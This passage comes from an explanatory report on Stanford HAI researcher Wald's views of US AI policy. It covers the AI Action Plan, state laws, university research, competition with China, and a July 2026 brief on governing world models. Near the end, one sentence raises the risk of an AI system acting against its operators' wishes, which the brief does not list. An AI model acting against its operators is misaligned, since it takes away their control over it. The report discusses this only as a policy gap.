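The Stanford group and the administration both saw inconsistent state laws as a problem, but they disagreed most clearly over how to deal with the states. The group had proposed cooperation, while the administration chose financial and legal pressure. The AI Action Plan said Washington should not interfere with "prudent" state laws, yet it told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding money and to limit funds where those rules might make the spending less effective. It didn't define a burdensome rule, which left agencies wide discretion. Trump went further in December 2025 with an order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework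 for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which instructed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

### HAI's criticism and the case for lighter rules

HAI published its assessment, *Inside Trump's Ambitious AI Action Plan* (2025), the day after the plan came out. Wald did not sign it, but Meinhardt, Zhang, King, Andreas Haupt and Elena Cryst did. They welcomed the plan's support for open models as the strongest in any federal document so far. They also approved of the plan's work on evaluation and its proposed research hub on AI and jobs.

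They doubted that agencies would carry out the plan. They counted 103 recommended actions, of which about a third had no lead agency. None had a timeline, and it was unclear whether any would receive new money. The plan is also only advisory. Most of the requirements in Biden's order had deadlines. The NAIRR centre shows that agencies can act without a deadline, but outsiders will find it harder to tell when an agency has failed to act.

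The five also found no clear federal commitment to protect the public from fraud, discrimination, privacy violations and child sexual exploitation. Their criticism is mostly fair. The plan includes work on fake evidence in courts and cites a law that Trump had signed against sexual deepfakes. M-25-21 still requires safeguards when the government uses AI. None of these measures amounts to a general policy on harm from private companies' systems. The plan also calls for a review of existing cases at the Federal Trade Commission, one of the main federal bodies that pursue fraud, to make sure they don't "unduly burden AI innovation".

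The administration made a stronger case for lighter rules in the plan than in the January fact sheet. In the plan, it complained that Biden's order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", which is easier to defend because it is a claim about what might have followed. In AGORA's copy of the plan, the administration also argued that the main obstacle to AI's benefits was that large organisations, especially in health care, were slow to use it. It proposed letting companies try systems under supervision, developing national standards for particular industries and having regulators apply existing law.

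That approach could work well for a hospital, which can demand test results before it buys a system, but it offers less to the patient, who has no say in the purchase. The administration's explanation for slow adoption also gives some support to the Stanford letter. The administration listed distrust and a lack of clear standards for governing AI and reducing its risks among the causes, and the signers had recommended disclosure and incident reporting partly to build trust.

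### Did the letter influence the plan?

The letter and the plan overlap, but that isn't evidence that the letter changed anything. OSTP received more than 10,000 comments, and many other respondents asked for the same things.

Most of the matching policies also had earlier origins. Under Biden, the government had launched the NAIRR pilot and the Commerce Department had advised against restricting open models. OMB confirmed the chief AI officers only 19 days after the letter's date, and Trump had ordered those rules revised in January, so the letter probably arrived too late to matter much.

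The rejections also suggest that the letter had little influence of its own. The administration accepted requests that fitted its existing aims and left out the disclosure rules and mandatory safe harbours, which would have put new duties on companies. If the letter had changed the administration's thinking, the plan would probably include at least one concession that officials had no other reason to make, but it contains no obvious one. The letter may still have strengthened the position of officials who already favoured the NAIRR or open models, but only those officials could confirm that.

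## How does Wald judge the direction of US AI strategy?

Wald's main concern about US AI strategy is that research depends too much on private companies. In 2026 he also began warning that officials are unprepared for AI that works in the physical world. He has said much less about particular presidents. Lists of his work from Stanford HAI and George Mason University include nothing on Trump's revocation of Biden's order or on the finished AI Action Plan. He signed the March 2025 letter of advice for the plan, but five colleagues wrote HAI's critical analysis of the plan that July.

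### Universities and the cost of AI research

In December 2024 Wald and five colleagues published *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI*, a brief on the gap between universities and companies in advanced AI research. According to Stanford HAI's list, the brief recommended policies to strengthen academia's role. In January 2025 Wald gave a seminar on why governments should invest more in public AI research, and made the case for universities in Forbes. He told The Stanford Daily that universities also needed reform to stay in the "AI game".

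Wald and seven colleagues made the argument at length in a letter to the White House science office on December 26, 2025, Stanford HAI's *Response to OSTP's Request for Information on Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise* (2025). They feared, as Wald and his co-authors had in the 2021 blueprint, that the prospect of profit would increasingly determine which research gets done. Industry produced 90% of notable AI models in 2024, up from 60% a year earlier. Yet deep learning, the ImageNet photo collection and diffusion models, which generate pictures, all began in academic labs.

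The signers also reused Wald's 2021 examples of GPS and the internet. The Defense Department built GPS and paid for the early internet, so these examples support the case for public funding better than the case for universities.

### How "team science" would work

The signers wanted the government to support what they called team science, a new way of organising academic research. A single professor with a grant often can't afford the engineers and computers that a large AI project needs. In a team, specialists in a field such as biology would work with computer scientists and software engineers, using shared data and computers.

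The teams would belong to a consortium of universities, government bodies and companies. Its members would share computing power, data, professional staff and purpose-built foundation models, which outsiders could also use. The signers proposed dedicated labs inspired by national laboratories such as SLAC, the accelerator laboratory at Stanford. Universities would also have to reconsider where these labs fit in their organization, so that the labs could work faster.

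The government would have to pay for a network of research centres and help build the partnerships with industry. The signers also repeated HAI's call for a permanent, fully funded NAIRR and wanted publicly funded AI projects to release their software and datasets.

They gave no budget and didn't explain who would choose the consortium's projects. The second omission matters more, because they accepted that only industry can currently supply some of these resources at the scale needed. A company that provides most of the computing power could steer research towards its own interests. AI Now and Data & Society had raised a similar objection to the research cloud in 2021, and the letter doesn't address it.

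HAI's own statistics give the proposal mixed support. Its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* found that most foundation models for science come from collaborations between sectors, as the letter recommends. But one genomics model outperformed another nearly 200 times its size. Some leading scientific work therefore needs much less computing power than the largest commercial models, and universities may be able to do it without a new consortium.

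The letter also warned that too few new AI PhDs stay in academia. The number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose by 22% between 2022 and 2024, and Stanford HAI found that the additional graduates took academic jobs. Many more graduates may still go to industry than to academia, but the drain doesn't seem to have worsened in those years. Stanford HAI's index found a sharper problem in immigration. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone. Neither the December letter nor the one Wald signed in March discusses immigration.

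By the following summer, the Trump administration was considering a plan to redirect billions of dollars in research money from universities to individuals to speed up AI innovation, according to PBS News Hour's *China's latest AI model threatens U.S. lead in tech race* (2026). Funding individuals might support unusual ideas that a committee would reject, but it wouldn't pay for the shared labs and permanent engineers that Wald and his colleagues wanted.

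### China and public opinion

In May 2025, Wald discussed how China was narrowing the performance gap on the podcast Technovation, in the episode *How should global leaders govern artificial intelligence responsibly without stifling innovation?* On April 13, 2026, he told Fox & Friends that Chinese models were now "neck and neck" with American ones, as quoted in Mediaite's *‘Not What We Want to Hear’*.

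He was presenting the 2026 AI Index, whose steering committee he sits on. The index reports that the leading American model, from Anthropic, was only 2.7% ahead of its best Chinese rival in March 2026. Private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. That comparison leaves out state investment funds, so it probably understates China's spending. The United States still produced more of the top models, while China led in research publications, patents and industrial robot installations.

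Wald attributed China's progress to openness. He said Chinese companies "release the recipe" for their models, so others in the country can build on them. This is plausible, but anyone abroad can use an open model too, so openness alone can't explain why China gained on the United States. His explanation also fits poorly with the claim in the March 2025 letter that China's progress did not depend on American openness.

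He told Fox that the United States could do the same and had already made "a bit of a pivot" towards open models. This was the closest he came to judging the Trump administration's approach, though he didn't mention the AI Action Plan. He saw public opinion as an obstacle, saying that 84% of people in China viewed AI models favourably, compared with 38% in the United States. He and a colleague discussed the same contrast in the Washington Post later that month.

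Fox News' *AI report shows China closing gap with US* garbled these figures by comparing the 84% with the 31% of Americans who "trust AI regulation". The 31% comes from a separate question. It is the share of Americans who trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly, according to Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of the index. That was the lowest share of any country surveyed, and the average was 54%.

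Wald didn't explain how unfavourable opinion would stop American companies from publishing their models. Such opinion is more likely to slow the use of AI, and figures in the same chapter suggest that lighter regulation wouldn't help. About 41% of Americans said federal regulation would not go far enough, while 27% said it would go too far. These results fit the March 2025 letter's argument that safeguards build trust.

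Other analysts doubt that competition with China should frame the discussion. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief*, a June 2026 discussion, Kyle Chan said the idea of a race "flattens everything and oversimplifies the dynamic". David Edelman thought that in the United States it served more as "a rationalization of policy". Neither was responding to Wald, but their point applies to his Fox interview, because a small gap between the best models doesn't show which country uses AI more productively or more safely.

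### The warning about world models

A world model is an AI system that represents an environment and predicts how it will change when someone acts in it. For example, it might predict what happens to traffic when a bridge closes, while a language model predicts the next word in a text. Developers hope to use world models to train robots and self-driving cars.

In April 2026 Wald told Politico that many lawmakers didn't know what a world model was. He said he had warned Congress about language models before ChatGPT appeared in 2022 and had been ignored, according to The Decoder's *Researchers warn US politics is repeating its ChatGPT mistake with world models*. He also feared that the country would repeat its difficulties with 5G mobile networks. American researchers might build the "brain" for a new generation of robots while the country lacked the supply chains to make their bodies.

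Officials had at least begun to consider the hardware. In March, companies had urged a House subcommittee to support a national strategy for AI and robotics, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI, Robotics Need US Strategy to Stave Off China, Industry Says* (2026). Members of Congress also introduced a bill that year to create a national robotics commission. But a robotics strategy could secure motors and sensors without addressing whether the simulations used to train robots are accurate.

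That question is central to *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald et al., 2026), a brief Wald published as joint lead author on July 27, 2026. The brief argues that a simulation can look convincing and still be wrong, and that every system trained in it inherits the error. For example, if a simulated city understates how slippery roads become in rain, a car trained there will learn to drive too fast, and it will still pass a safety test run in the same simulation.

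The AI Index reports that robots succeeded in 89.4% of attempts on a simulated test of handling objects, but in only 12% of real household tasks. Because the tasks differ, the gap gives only a rough idea of how far simulations are from everyday conditions, but it supports the brief's demand for real-world tests.

### What the July 2026 brief recommends

Zhang and colleagues thought a rigid set of rules would be "premature and ill-conceived" for such a new technology. They wanted safeguards to depend on how people use a system, with little oversight for an architect's visualisation tool and a great deal for a model that steers a robot. Wald made the same point himself on August 4 in Stanford HAI's *Why Governing World Models Is AI's Next Big Policy Challenge* (2026), saying that "we can't regulate world models as a single category".

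The brief's most urgent recommendation is better testing of world models. No existing benchmark gives officials an adequate basis for approving one where safety is at stake. Under this proposal, NIST would develop shared evaluation methods, and the agencies responsible for each industry would define the conditions a system must handle. Until those methods are ready, regulators would continue to require rigorous field tests.

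Zhang and colleagues also wanted someone other than the developer to run the tests and choose the test conditions. A city buying a self-driving shuttle can't safely stage hundreds of near-collisions, so it may have to rely on simulation. The most useful simulator often belongs to the company selling the shuttle, because it contains private details of the vehicle's sensors and known faults. Zhang and colleagues therefore wanted agencies to use their purchasing power to demand independent testing and access to the seller's simulator.

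Public money would also pay for data on how robots move and what results. Developers can't simply copy this data from the internet. They have to collect it by operating real machines, which favours companies that already own many of them. In the brief, Zhang and colleagues therefore call on the NAIRR to build shared collections of this data and simulations for public purposes such as disaster response. Some companies already publish datasets and tools, and Zhang and colleagues say only that the market "may still underprovide" what universities and public agencies need. They don't estimate the shortfall, so the case for a large public programme is incomplete.

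Other recommendations deal with privacy and accidents. After validating a simulator, its developers would delete the raw sensor data they no longer needed. Robots and vehicles would keep a time-stamped record of what they sensed, inferred and did, so that investigators could work out who was responsible for an accident.

Several of the brief's backers and authors have a stake in its subject. HAI has received money from Nvidia and Google, which both develop world models. Fei-Fei Li, who co-wrote the brief, runs World Labs, a start-up in the same field, and the brief uses her classification of world models from the company's blog. The brief discloses all of this. Its preference for flexible rules and public support suits these companies, but its demands for independent tests and access to private simulators would cost them money.

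### How much weight does Wald give to severe risks?

In the August interview, Wald said that language models mainly create risks of misinformation, bias and copyright violation, but that errors by world models "can injure, destroy property, or cost lives" when those models guide machines. He called the gap in governance "enormous".

The contrast understates the danger of language models. Help with making a pathogen, one of the incidents to be reported under the March 2025 letter's proposal, could lead to many more deaths than a faulty robot.

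The July brief warns that attackers could corrupt a weapon's picture of its surroundings, and that two countries' autonomous systems could misread each other and escalate a crisis. *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models* (Tran, 2026), a primer for the Institute for Security and Technology, also treats world models as a security issue. But the July brief's list of security risks doesn't include an AI system that acts against its operators' wishes. Anyone who considers that the gravest danger would find the agenda too narrow, although independent tests and detailed records would help with that problem too.

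### Since the September 2026 accord

Wald made all these judgements before September 29, 2026, when President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. Six companies have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

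Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (2026) lists Wald as a speaker at a seminar on the July brief, held the day after the signing. The lists of his work contain no comment on the accord, but their latest entries are from July and August, so they wouldn't show one. Shana Lynch, not Wald, wrote Stanford HAI's *AI’s Future Is Still a Choice* (November 18), an article on the institute's autumn conference.
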